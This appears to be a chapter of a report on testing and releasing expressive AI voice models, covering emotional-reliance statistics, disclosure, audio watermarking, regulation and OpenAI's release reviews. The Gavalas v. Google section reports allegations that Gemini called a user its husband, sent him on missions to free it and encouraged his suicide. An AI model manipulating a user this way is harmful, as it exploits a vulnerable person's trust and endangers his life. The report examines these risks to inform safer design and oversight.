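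A non-significant result is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a real decline. By convention, researchers want 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a true difference of the stated size four times out of five. For a true drop from 0.88 to 0.82, the number of independent prompts each model must answer is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 551

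The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.06 is the drop the test is meant to detect.

The developer needs fewer prompts if both models answer the same ones, because the difficulty of the prompts then affects both equally. Suppose that only the old model passes on 8% of the prompts and only the new one on 2%. The models disagree on 10%, and the number needed falls to:

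*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.06²) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 210

OpenAI's own statement gives a clue to the size of its test. With independent prompts, a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 becomes significant at about 270 prompts per model:

1.96² × 0.2532 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 270

OpenAI therefore probably used fewer than that, or fewer than about 390 if rounding exaggerated the drop. A test with 270 prompts would miss a true six-point decline about half the time. These limits would be higher if many prompts came from the same conversations, because those prompts would not be independent.

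The drop could reflect chance or a real decline. GPT-Live-1's improvement on synthetic prompts does not show which, because those prompts test clearer cases. The next step is to repeat the test on 600 or more recordings.

The test measures only whether the model's replies are appropriate, so listeners could still become dependent on a model with a perfect score.

### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide that October. His father sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

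Gavalas's family claims that Gemini's tone changed after he started using its voice feature, Gemini Live. He had been using Gemini for writing and shopping, according to The Guardian's *Google faces lawsuit after Gemini chatbot allegedly instructed man to kill himself*. On the night the voice feature appeared, he told it, "You're way too real." The Decoder reported that the escalation began after he turned on Gemini Live and upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could detect and respond to emotion in his voice.

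The lawsuit alleges that Gemini called Gavalas its husband, sent him on real-world missions to free it, and encouraged his suicide. His family's lawyer told Fortune (2026) that Gavalas believed Gemini was sentient. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the lawsuit also alleges that Google engineered Gemini Live to make people talk for longer, and that Gavalas's account triggered 38 warnings about sensitive content without anyone intervening.

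Google expressed condolences and denied that it had designed Gemini to encourage violence or self-harm. It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

Even if every allegation is true, the case would not show how much the voice contributed. Gavalas started using the voice and a stronger model at around the same time, and the messages CBS News quoted from the complaint would be dangerous in writing too. Google's records could help separate these causes by showing how his daily use and the warnings changed after he turned on the voice.

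According to IBTimes UK, the family wants the court to order automatic shutdowns when Gemini detects self-harm content, a ban on romantic "soulmate" talk, and human review of crises. A shutdown alone could leave a desperate person without a response, so the product should connect the user to a human before it ends the call.

### Laws on companion products

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

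The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it would probably not cover a pharmacy's phone line. It also exempts voice-controlled speakers, but only if they do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker with an expressive speech-to-speech model could easily lose that exemption after a software update.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether manipulation is the system's objective or its effect. The Act also forbids exploiting weaknesses that result from someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

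A separate rule in the Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, including the voice, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A language tutor that hears frustration in a pupil's voice and adapts its lesson might break this rule in a school. The same feature could be lawful in a consumer app, subject to other conditions. A developer should be able to turn the feature off for particular customers.

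China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft told providers not to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user speaks explicitly of suicide. It also proposed banning AI companions from obstructing users who want to leave, and from imitating the relatives of elderly users, for whom a familiar voice could be especially persuasive. Developers need to check the final text, since regulators often revise such drafts.

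### A test plan

A developer should start with scripted conversations, which are quick and put no users at risk. The Microsoft scripts are a good basis, and the developer can add others in which the user says goodbye, mentions a friend's invitation or claims that the model is the only one who understands them. Reviewers should also listen for the model saying a sad "oh, already?" when the user leaves.

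If the model passes, the developer can run a trial with volunteers:

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Groups | Randomly assign people to text, a restrained voice, an expressive voice, or no chatbot. Give the three chatbot groups the same persona and instructions on what to say. |
| Duration | Eight weeks of use, and a follow-up one month later |
| Questionnaires | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, before the first conversation and every two weeks |
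| Behaviour | Minutes of use, late-night use, failed attempts to end a conversation, and time spent with other people |
| Main comparison | The plain difference between the groups, without adjusting for minutes of use |

The group without a chatbot needs something else to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to the companion app Replika for 21 days while others played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the 2026 review that also covered the goodbye tactics. Without the word-game group, the researchers might have mistaken an ordinary daily habit for attachment to an AI.

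The trial must also be large enough. Suppose that the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.11 points in emotional dependence, the largest that Fang and colleagues found between voice and text. With a standard deviation of 0.73, and a correlation of 0.7 between first and last scores, each group needs:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.73² × (1 − 0.7²) ÷ 0.11² ≈ 352

If only 39% of participants finish, as in the MIT trial, the developer must recruit about 900 people per group for 352 to finish. The tenth who use the model most would be only about 35 people in each group, so the developer should recruit extra people who already talk to chatbots for an hour or more a day.

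In exploratory results from the MIT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent, and people with a strong tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier. The developer should also recruit enough lonely adults and people who have used companion chatbots to report each group's results separately. It should not assign children or people with recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis to weeks of conversation with an untested voice. Clinicians can begin with scripts and supervised sessions for these groups.

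Eight weeks may still be too short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less interaction with other people. That process could take months, so monitoring after launch has to cover the longer term.

The developer should test persuasion in a separate experiment, with the same model speaking to one group and writing to another, and a human speaker for comparison. It should run the experiment once with equal time and once with equal numbers of words, to find out whether speech is less persuasive or just slower. It should measure opinions before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and again a week and a month later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a written conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so the near-zero effect OpenAI reported for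 voice after one week may not apply elsewhere.

The experiment should also measure what people do, for instance by letting them donate part of their payment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a voice that changes few opinions might still get people to sign something or give money.

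The developer should write the stopping rule before the first participant starts. A participant's report of suicidal thoughts, or a one-point rise in their dependence, could prompt a call from a clinician within a day. Participants should be able to leave at any time with full pay. Ending access abruptly can also cause harm. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research in which Replika users felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. Unless the conversations are dangerous, it is kinder to reduce them over a week or two with human support.

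An independent board could examine the results every two weeks and stop any version whose users are becoming significantly more dependent than the text group. With four such checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. A threshold of 1.8% at each check would lower that to about 5%, but the board would be slower to notice real harm. The 5% threshold is the better choice here because a false alarm would delay the developer, whereas missing real harm may damage participants' health. If the board stops the expressive voice, the trial can continue with the restrained one.

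## Telling listeners that the voice is artificial

People can't reliably hear that a good synthetic voice is artificial, so a developer that wants them to know has to tell them. The model can say so at the start of the conversation and again later, or its voice can sound like a machine throughout. The developer can also add a watermark, but only someone with a recording and the right software can detect it.

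### A statement at the start of the call

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings. In the recordings, it asked a hair salon for an appointment and a restaurant for a table, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" as a person would. Duplex did not say it was a machine, and the employees who answered gave no sign of noticing. Critics objected that Google was deceiving people who had never agreed to talk to software. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself as automated, and in demonstrations that June the system introduced itself as Google's automated booking service.

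Even that statement was sometimes wrong. The New York Times reported in 2019 that humans started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15% of the others, so a human took part in roughly 36%:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.36

A service that works this way needs wording that covers both cases, such as "I'm an AI assistant, and a colleague may join the call."

A spoken statement at the start of a call reaches only the people who hear it and understand the language. A husband who takes the phone from his wife halfway through will miss it, as will anyone who later hears a clip from the middle of the call. Callers also talk over greetings, so a full-duplex model that stops when interrupted may never finish the sentence that identifies it. The developer can have the software check whether the whole statement played and repeat it if not. The developer should also test the wording, because a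 worried caller who hears "Hi, it's Emma, your virtual assistant" may not realize that Emma is a machine.

### What disclosure changes

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell listeners that a voice is artificial. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company. A voice chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient human staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt with the chatbot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

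The content of the sales call hadn't changed, so some customers may have turned down an offer that suited them. But the experiment shows that the information affected their decisions, which is a strong argument for giving it to them. The result comes from one product in one country. Few people had talked to a capable AI model at the time, so the effect may be smaller now.

Disclosure does not weaken every kind of influence. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans written arguments about public policy. The arguments changed opinions by about the same amount whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. This result may not apply to speech, because a reader can judge a written argument on its merits, while a customer on a sales call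 also has to decide whether to trust the seller.

There is less evidence on how disclosure affects attachment. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. This suggests that disclosure may make a conversation less comforting. It didn't prevent dependence in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, where some participants became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT even though they all knew they were talking to it.

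### Reminders during the conversation

Repeated reminders can reach people who missed the disclosure at the start or who have begun to treat the model as a person. Their timing matters more than their number. New York's law on AI companions requires a reminder at least every three hours of continuing conversation. In the MIT trial, the group that talked longest averaged about six minutes a day, so a three-hour timer would almost never have gone off.

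Linking reminders to events makes more sense. The model could identify itself again when a new person joins the call, when it returns after a transfer, or when the user talks to it as if it were human. If the user asks whether it is human, the model should always say that it is not, even if a customer has given it a human name and told it to stay in character.

Reminders can also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeatedly telling isolated people that their companion is not human may distress them without weakening their attachment. They did not test this in a trial, but a developer could easily do so by varying the reminders in a study of emotional reliance. Someone who has just mentioned suicide needs help first, and the model can say that it is an AI while offering that help, for example, "I'm an AI, so I'd like to connect you to a person now."

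### A voice that sounds artificial

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that robotic timbre and unnatural rhythm once made synthetic voices fairly easy to recognise by ear. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) lamented the loss of that warning after Block introduced Dessa, its model that laughs and interrupts as people do. Croucher acknowledged that such a voice could make a health line easier for elderly callers to use and comfort people who are lonely, but pointed out that the warmth that reassures an elderly caller would also make her less wary if a criminal were using the voice.

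The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed bringing the warning back. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, they argued that an AI model, unlike a person, cannot be a friend, and that listeners need to know when they are dealing with a machine whose agenda someone else set. They thought a label could not cover every form of AI speech, and wanted a signal that works in any language and in a one-second clip.

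Their solution was a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. One way to mix the effect with the original voice is:

output = voice × [(1 − *m*) + *m* × sin(2π*ft*)]

Here *t* is time in seconds, *f* is the frequency of the low tone and *m* is the strength of the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggested a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. Multiplying two tones produces new tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies, so the effect adds tones to the voice that the listener hears as a buzz. For example, when *f* is 30 Hz and *m* is 0.2, a 200 Hz component of the voice gains new tones at 170 and 230 Hz, each one-eighth as strong as the remaining 200 Hz component.

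The new tones are close in frequency to the old ones, so a phone line that carries the voice should carry most of the buzz too. The buzz would also remain in a short clip or a recording of a recording, and listeners would not need software to notice it.

The effect can cause problems for people who depend on hearing speech clearly. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that it does not make speech harder to understand, but a reader with slightly impaired hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to follow. Other readers called the sound grating or mistook it for a bad connection, which would be easy to do on a phone. These are a few readers' reactions to demonstration clips, and Schneier and Raghavan expected companies to find better settings. Still, a developer should test any such effect with people who are hard of hearing and with blind people who listen to synthetic speech for hours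 a day.

The rule would be hardest to justify for people who speak through a synthetic voice, and they would need an exemption. Without one, the young patient whose speech doctors restored with OpenAI's Voice Engine would sound like a machine in every conversation.

A distinctive buzz would make an AI voice hard to confuse with a calm person's. One reader suggested making AI voices duller instead, but people would then confuse them with humans who speak evenly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), most listeners judged six of eight AI-generated clips to be human and five of eight human recordings to be AI. They took smooth, flat or steadily paced speech as the sign of a machine.

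The other objection is that criminals would ignore the rule. Schneier and Raghavan expected this and replied that most AI speech will come from major companies, which can follow a standard. That is a good answer for ordinary business calls but a weaker one for fraud, because people who get used to hearing a buzz from machines may become more willing to believe a clean voice. To learn how large this effect is, researchers would need to compare people who have lived with marked voices with people who have not. Either way, families can protect themselves by agreeing on a secret word, as the FBI and Croucher have recommended.

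Schneier and Raghavan's proposal is most useful where callers did not choose to speak to an AI model and can't see a screen. A spoken statement takes those callers less effort than an audible effect, so a developer should start with the statement and consider adding a mild effect if tests show that people miss or forget what it said.

### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a slight change to the sound, in a pattern that software can find and people can't hear. Google DeepMind's *SynthID* describes how the company's watermark works for music:

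1. Software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
2. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram.
3. It converts the spectrogram back into sound, shaping the change so that listeners don't notice it.
4. A detector later scans the audio for the watermark, and can check separate stretches to find out which parts are artificial.

Some watermarks carry a short message in bits, each a 0 or a 1. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detector reads the bits and reports a watermark if enough of them match the expected message. About half would match by chance, so the developer must decide how many mismatches to accept.

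Suppose the message has 16 bits and a phone line leaves the detector able to read 91% of them correctly. That is close to the lower end of what *CallShield* (2026), a system for authenticating callers, achieved under several common distortions. If errors are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | Watermarked clips found | Unmarked clips flagged by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits must match | 0.91^16 ≈ 22% | 1 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.0015% |
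| Up to 3 bits may be wrong | About 95% | 697 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 1.1% |

A 16-bit message can have three or fewer wrong bits in 697 ways. Accepting these errors makes the watermark usable on a poor line, but a service that checks a million unmarked clips would wrongly flag about 11,000 of them. A longer message or an error-correcting code improves the trade-off, and *CallShield* adds such a code.

### Compression, phone lines and re-recording

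A traditional phone line samples speech 8,000 times a second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz and removes any part of a watermark stored there. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark stored partly between about 2,150 and 7,320 Hz, and a phone line would carry little more than a third of that range. The researchers therefore made a version for phone audio that uses frequencies between 345 and 3,618 Hz. Their software verified it in all 72 of their simulated emergency calls, under each of eight kinds of processing.

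The effect of compression varies widely between watermarks. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) tested two established watermarks, AudioSeal and WavMark, in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested a watermark for a human caller's live speech rather than an AI voice, but that watermark has to survive the same phone systems.

| Watermark | Compression | Watermarks detected |
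|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% |
| WavMark | MP3 at 32 kbps | 96.7% |
| AudioSeal | Neural codec at 6 kbps | 60.5% |
| WavMark | Neural codec at 6 kbps | None |
| Ultrasound Watermark | G.711, a standard phone codec | 98% |
| Ultrasound Watermark | Opus, an internet call codec, at 96 kbps | 97% |
| Ultrasound Watermark | Opus at 48 kbps | 8% |

At the lower Opus setting, the detector also flagged 50% of unmarked speech, so a positive result was no evidence that the speech was marked. Even with no compression, it flagged 19% of unmarked speech. A detection rate is therefore useful only alongside the false alarm rate.

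Neural codecs, which speech-to-speech models rely on, are a particular problem for inaudible watermarks because engineers design them to discard whatever a listener won't miss. In tests on Moshi, *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) found that watermarks added after generation almost vanished when Moshi's codec processed the speech once more. A watermark built into the generation process was still detectable in 80.7% of answers after eight rounds. Developers may get better results by marking speech as the model generates it than by adding a watermark afterward.

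Re-recording is even harder for a watermark to survive. A relative who receives a suspicious call may put it on speaker and record it with another phone. Wen and colleagues imitated this by playing marked audio through a laptop's speaker and recording it from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. Most of the nine watermarks they tested became unreadable even at the shortest distance, and none passed at 5 metres. They used only five clips for each watermark, but the failures were large enough to make the general result believable. Yang and colleagues say their watermark is not meant to survive re-recording.

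There is also no good general-purpose detector for watermarks. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on six kinds of watermark. Given one marked and one unmarked clip, it rated the marked clip as more likely to be watermarked about 88% of the time for the kinds it was trained on, but only about 63% of the time for new kinds in new languages or accents, where guessing would score 50%. For now, someone who wants to check a recording needs the right detector for each company's watermark.

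### SynthID in GPT-Live

OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that supported audio from GPT-Live now carries SynthID. This covers speech from ChatGPT Voice and speech that outside companies generate with the model through OpenAI's API. The same day, OpenAI extended its public verification tool from images to audio (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

A user uploads one file and learns whether the tool found a supported signal. Developers can run the same check from their own software. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives a limit of 60 seconds for audio, so someone with a recording of a ten-minute call has to split it first. The tool can't warn listeners during a call, and it doesn't check for other companies' AI speech. OpenAI tells users not to use the result to infer which account made a recording.

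A negative result doesn't show that a voice is human. The recording may predate the watermark, or compression may have damaged it. How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how well the watermark survived. Suppose that half of the recordings a bank examines come from GPT-Live, and ignore false alarms. If the tool finds 98% of the watermarks, the probability that a recording with a negative result still came from GPT-Live is:

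0.5 × 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5) ≈ 2%

If phone compression reduces the detection rate to 40%, the probability rises to about 38%. OpenAI has not published the tool's detection rate for phone calls. Google DeepMind wrote that SynthID withstands added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes, but it was describing music. Until OpenAI publishes figures for speech over common phone systems, a bank or a journalist should treat a positive result as useful evidence but give almost no weight to a negative result from a phone recording.

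### The law in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, but that is hard to claim for a realistic voice on the phone. A company that puts a voice service into use under its own name may count as the provider, even if it bought the underlying model.

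Providers of systems that generate audio must also mark it so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to bring the date forward to 2 December 2026. OpenAI could have used the extra time for GPT-Live, which was on the market before August, but it added the watermark two days before the article took effect. Developers should confirm the deadline for older systems in the published amendment.

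A company that uses a deepfake, such as a convincing clone of a real spokesperson, has a separate duty to disclose it. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. The Commission's first draft, from December 2025, combined several kinds of marking because no single technique was good enough. For audio deepfakes longer than 30 seconds, it called for spoken notices at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Later drafts could change this, so developers should work from the final version.

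### The law in the United States

No general federal law requires anyone to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. The Federal Communications Commission ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls. Anyone who uses such a voice to call mobile or home phones therefore generally needs the recipient's consent and must identify the business responsible at the start of the message. That law does not require callers to say that the voice is AI-generated. The Commission proposed a rule in August 2024 that would require this disclosure, but a proposal is not binding. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the Commission's reading of the robocall law, so a judge could rule that AI voices are not "artificial" under it.

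These rules concern calls that a company makes. A pharmacy that answers its phone with an AI model has to look mainly to state law:

| State law | In force since | Main requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Disclose a bot instead of using it to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | It covers online accounts, so probably not phone calls. |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, narrowed in 2025 | Tell consumers the truth if they clearly ask whether they are dealing with AI | Only licensed professions must volunteer it, in high-risk conversations. |
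| California's law on recorded calls | January 2025 | Tell recipients of automatically dialled messages if the recorded voice is artificial | It concerns recorded messages, not live conversations. |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Tell consumers if they could reasonably mistake a chatbot for a human, in text or speech | It covers only trade and commerce. |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026, after a delay from January | Put hidden marks in AI-generated audio and offer a free detection tool | It covers only providers with more than a million monthly users, and requires no spoken statement. |

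A company that serves several states would find it simpler to tell every caller at the start that they are speaking with an AI than to work out which law applies to each one. Separate laws on companion chatbots may require further reminders.

### The law in China

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require services that generate or imitate voices to label the audio in two ways. They must add a label that people can notice, such as a spoken notice at the start, end or a suitable point in the middle of the audio, or a visible sign in the app. They must also put hidden information about the content and its provider in the file. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. A provider can give a user a file without the audible label if the user asks for it, but must explain the user's own duty to label it and keep a record for at least six months.

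The accompanying national standard allows the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short, long, then short, short) in place of spoken words. It takes about a second, works in any language and leaves the voice clear for people who are hard of hearing. But it helps only listeners who know what it means.

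## Deciding whether, when and to whom to release

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the voice to the public. That is harder if the company has already set the launch date, as OpenAI had for GPT-4o in 2024.

### The dispute over GPT-4o's tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a May launch date. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI compressed the tests into one week and invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

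A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that the timing was "squeezed" but that a week was enough. He had warned OpenAI's leaders in April that time would be short, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful and promised more time in future.

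The two sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Employees expected the model to pass, and the party may reflect that confidence, but it would still have made a bad result more awkward to report. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, that the group would have little time to study them. The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its release date without releasing a version that had failed. But it could protect the public only from dangers that testers could find within the week.

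The week of tests was not the time OpenAI spent testing the voice. In May it released GPT-4o with text output only, and the voice followed in stages:

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers begin work, including on speech. |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches the text version and demonstrates the voice. |
| Late June | The outside testers finish, and OpenAI postpones the first release of the voice by a month. |
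| 30 July | A small group of paying subscribers gets the voice. |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card. |
| 24 September | OpenAI starts to extend the voice to its other paying subscribers. |

OpenAI said it postponed the release to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, and to prepare its servers for millions of users.

Most of the catastrophic-risk tests concerned text. OpenAI wrote that it ran them throughout training, with a final round before launch. Its study of how persuasive the voice was included a follow-up survey a week later, so the study can hardly have fitted into the disputed week.

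The order of events was still poor in two respects. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model's autonomy and its capacity for scheming only after the text launch, so their findings could not have stopped that launch. The first subscribers also had the voice for nine days before OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI published the GPT-Live card on the day of the launch.

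### Who signs off at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The review has five steps:

1. Staff test the model's capabilities and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders.
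2. The group decides whether the model has reached a level called High, at which it would significantly increase an existing risk, or Critical, at which it would create a new kind of risk. It can also ask for deeper research.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different form of release.
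5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

The group therefore only advises, and the leaders who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for leaders to overrule the group quietly.

Before GPT-Live launched, the group concluded that neither version of the model, working alone, could plausibly reach High in any tracked category. Those categories are now biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI explained that GPT-Live cannot run code and has few tools of its own. The company skipped the self-improvement tests because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a text model it had already released.

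These are good reasons, but GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a stronger model, which OpenAI planned to keep replacing with newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A developer that connects its voice to such a model needs a new review, even though the voice sounds the same. OpenAI has promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before giving it more tools.

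The framework also leaves out most of what can go wrong with a voice, such as drift, an accidental resemblance or a lonely user's dependence, because these problems will not kill thousands of people at once. OpenAI tested for some of them, but its card for GPT-Live doesn't name the person who judged the results acceptable or give a score that would have stopped the launch. GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and the public doesn't know why OpenAI decided that the score was good enough.

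Responsibility for the tracked risks came into dispute in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different subjects. The spokesperson did not mention anyone in charge of persuasion or emotional reliance.

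### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a rule that could have stopped it from launching a model with a very persuasive voice. The rule was in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023 and which was in force when OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o. The framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that scored high in any of these categories until safeguards brought its score down to medium. GPT-4o scored low on persuasion for voice and medium for text, so neither score blocked its release.

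OpenAI removed persuasion on 15 April 2025. Under the new version, it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the framework's threshold.
- **Net new:** people could not have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
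- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would be felt at once, or nobody could repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it fails. It probably doesn't fail the second, measurability, since OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's persuasiveness a year earlier. It is less clear that persuasion meets the last three, which require the risk to be severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Propaganda is much older than AI, and a person who has changed their mind can change it back.

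OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures that cover persuasion instead: the Model Spec, limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also committed to keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being. These measures restrict what the model and its users may do, but none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would delay a release. A ban on manipulation would also miss the effect Frantzi and colleagues found, in which a voice with no assigned position still shifted people's opinions.

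Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for also leaving persuasion off its second list, "research categories", which covers dangers that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. This criticism is hard to answer because OpenAI's stated reason explains only why persuasion is missing from the first list.

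European law may bring back assessments of harmful manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, includes it among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its duties under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models. A voice model may not be powerful enough for these duties to apply, even if the text model behind it is.

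### Reviews at other companies and OpenAI's newer process

Most large developers now have a written policy for dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the usual features of these policies, though each company organises it differently.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. A team separate from the model's developers tests important models and reports to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council before release. In principle, an exceptionally manipulative Gemini voice should reach a formal limit. Google publishes so little about its safety tests of speech that outsiders can't tell how the limit works in practice.

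Microsoft focuses more on how customers will use a system. Its Responsible AI Standard requires staff to write an impact assessment, and a central office reviews sensitive uses, including those that could cause physical or psychological injury. Customers must also apply before they can create a custom voice. This kind of review works well for voices, because a voice that is harmless on a pharmacy's phone line may be harmful in a companion app. It works less well for a model that anyone can download, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice.

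OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a newer process. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can. OpenAI examines the alerts from employees' use before it releases the model. It also said that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed longer to bring them up to its safety standards. Testing time was cut short in 2024, so these delays are useful evidence that OpenAI can postpone a launch.

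Having staff use the model first would help with a voice too, since they can talk to it for weeks at home and in the car. But employees know how the model works and have colleagues to talk to, so they are poor stand-ins for a lonely widower or a 14-year-old. OpenAI wrote the process for its most capable models, and a weaker voice model may get a lighter review even though more people confide in it.

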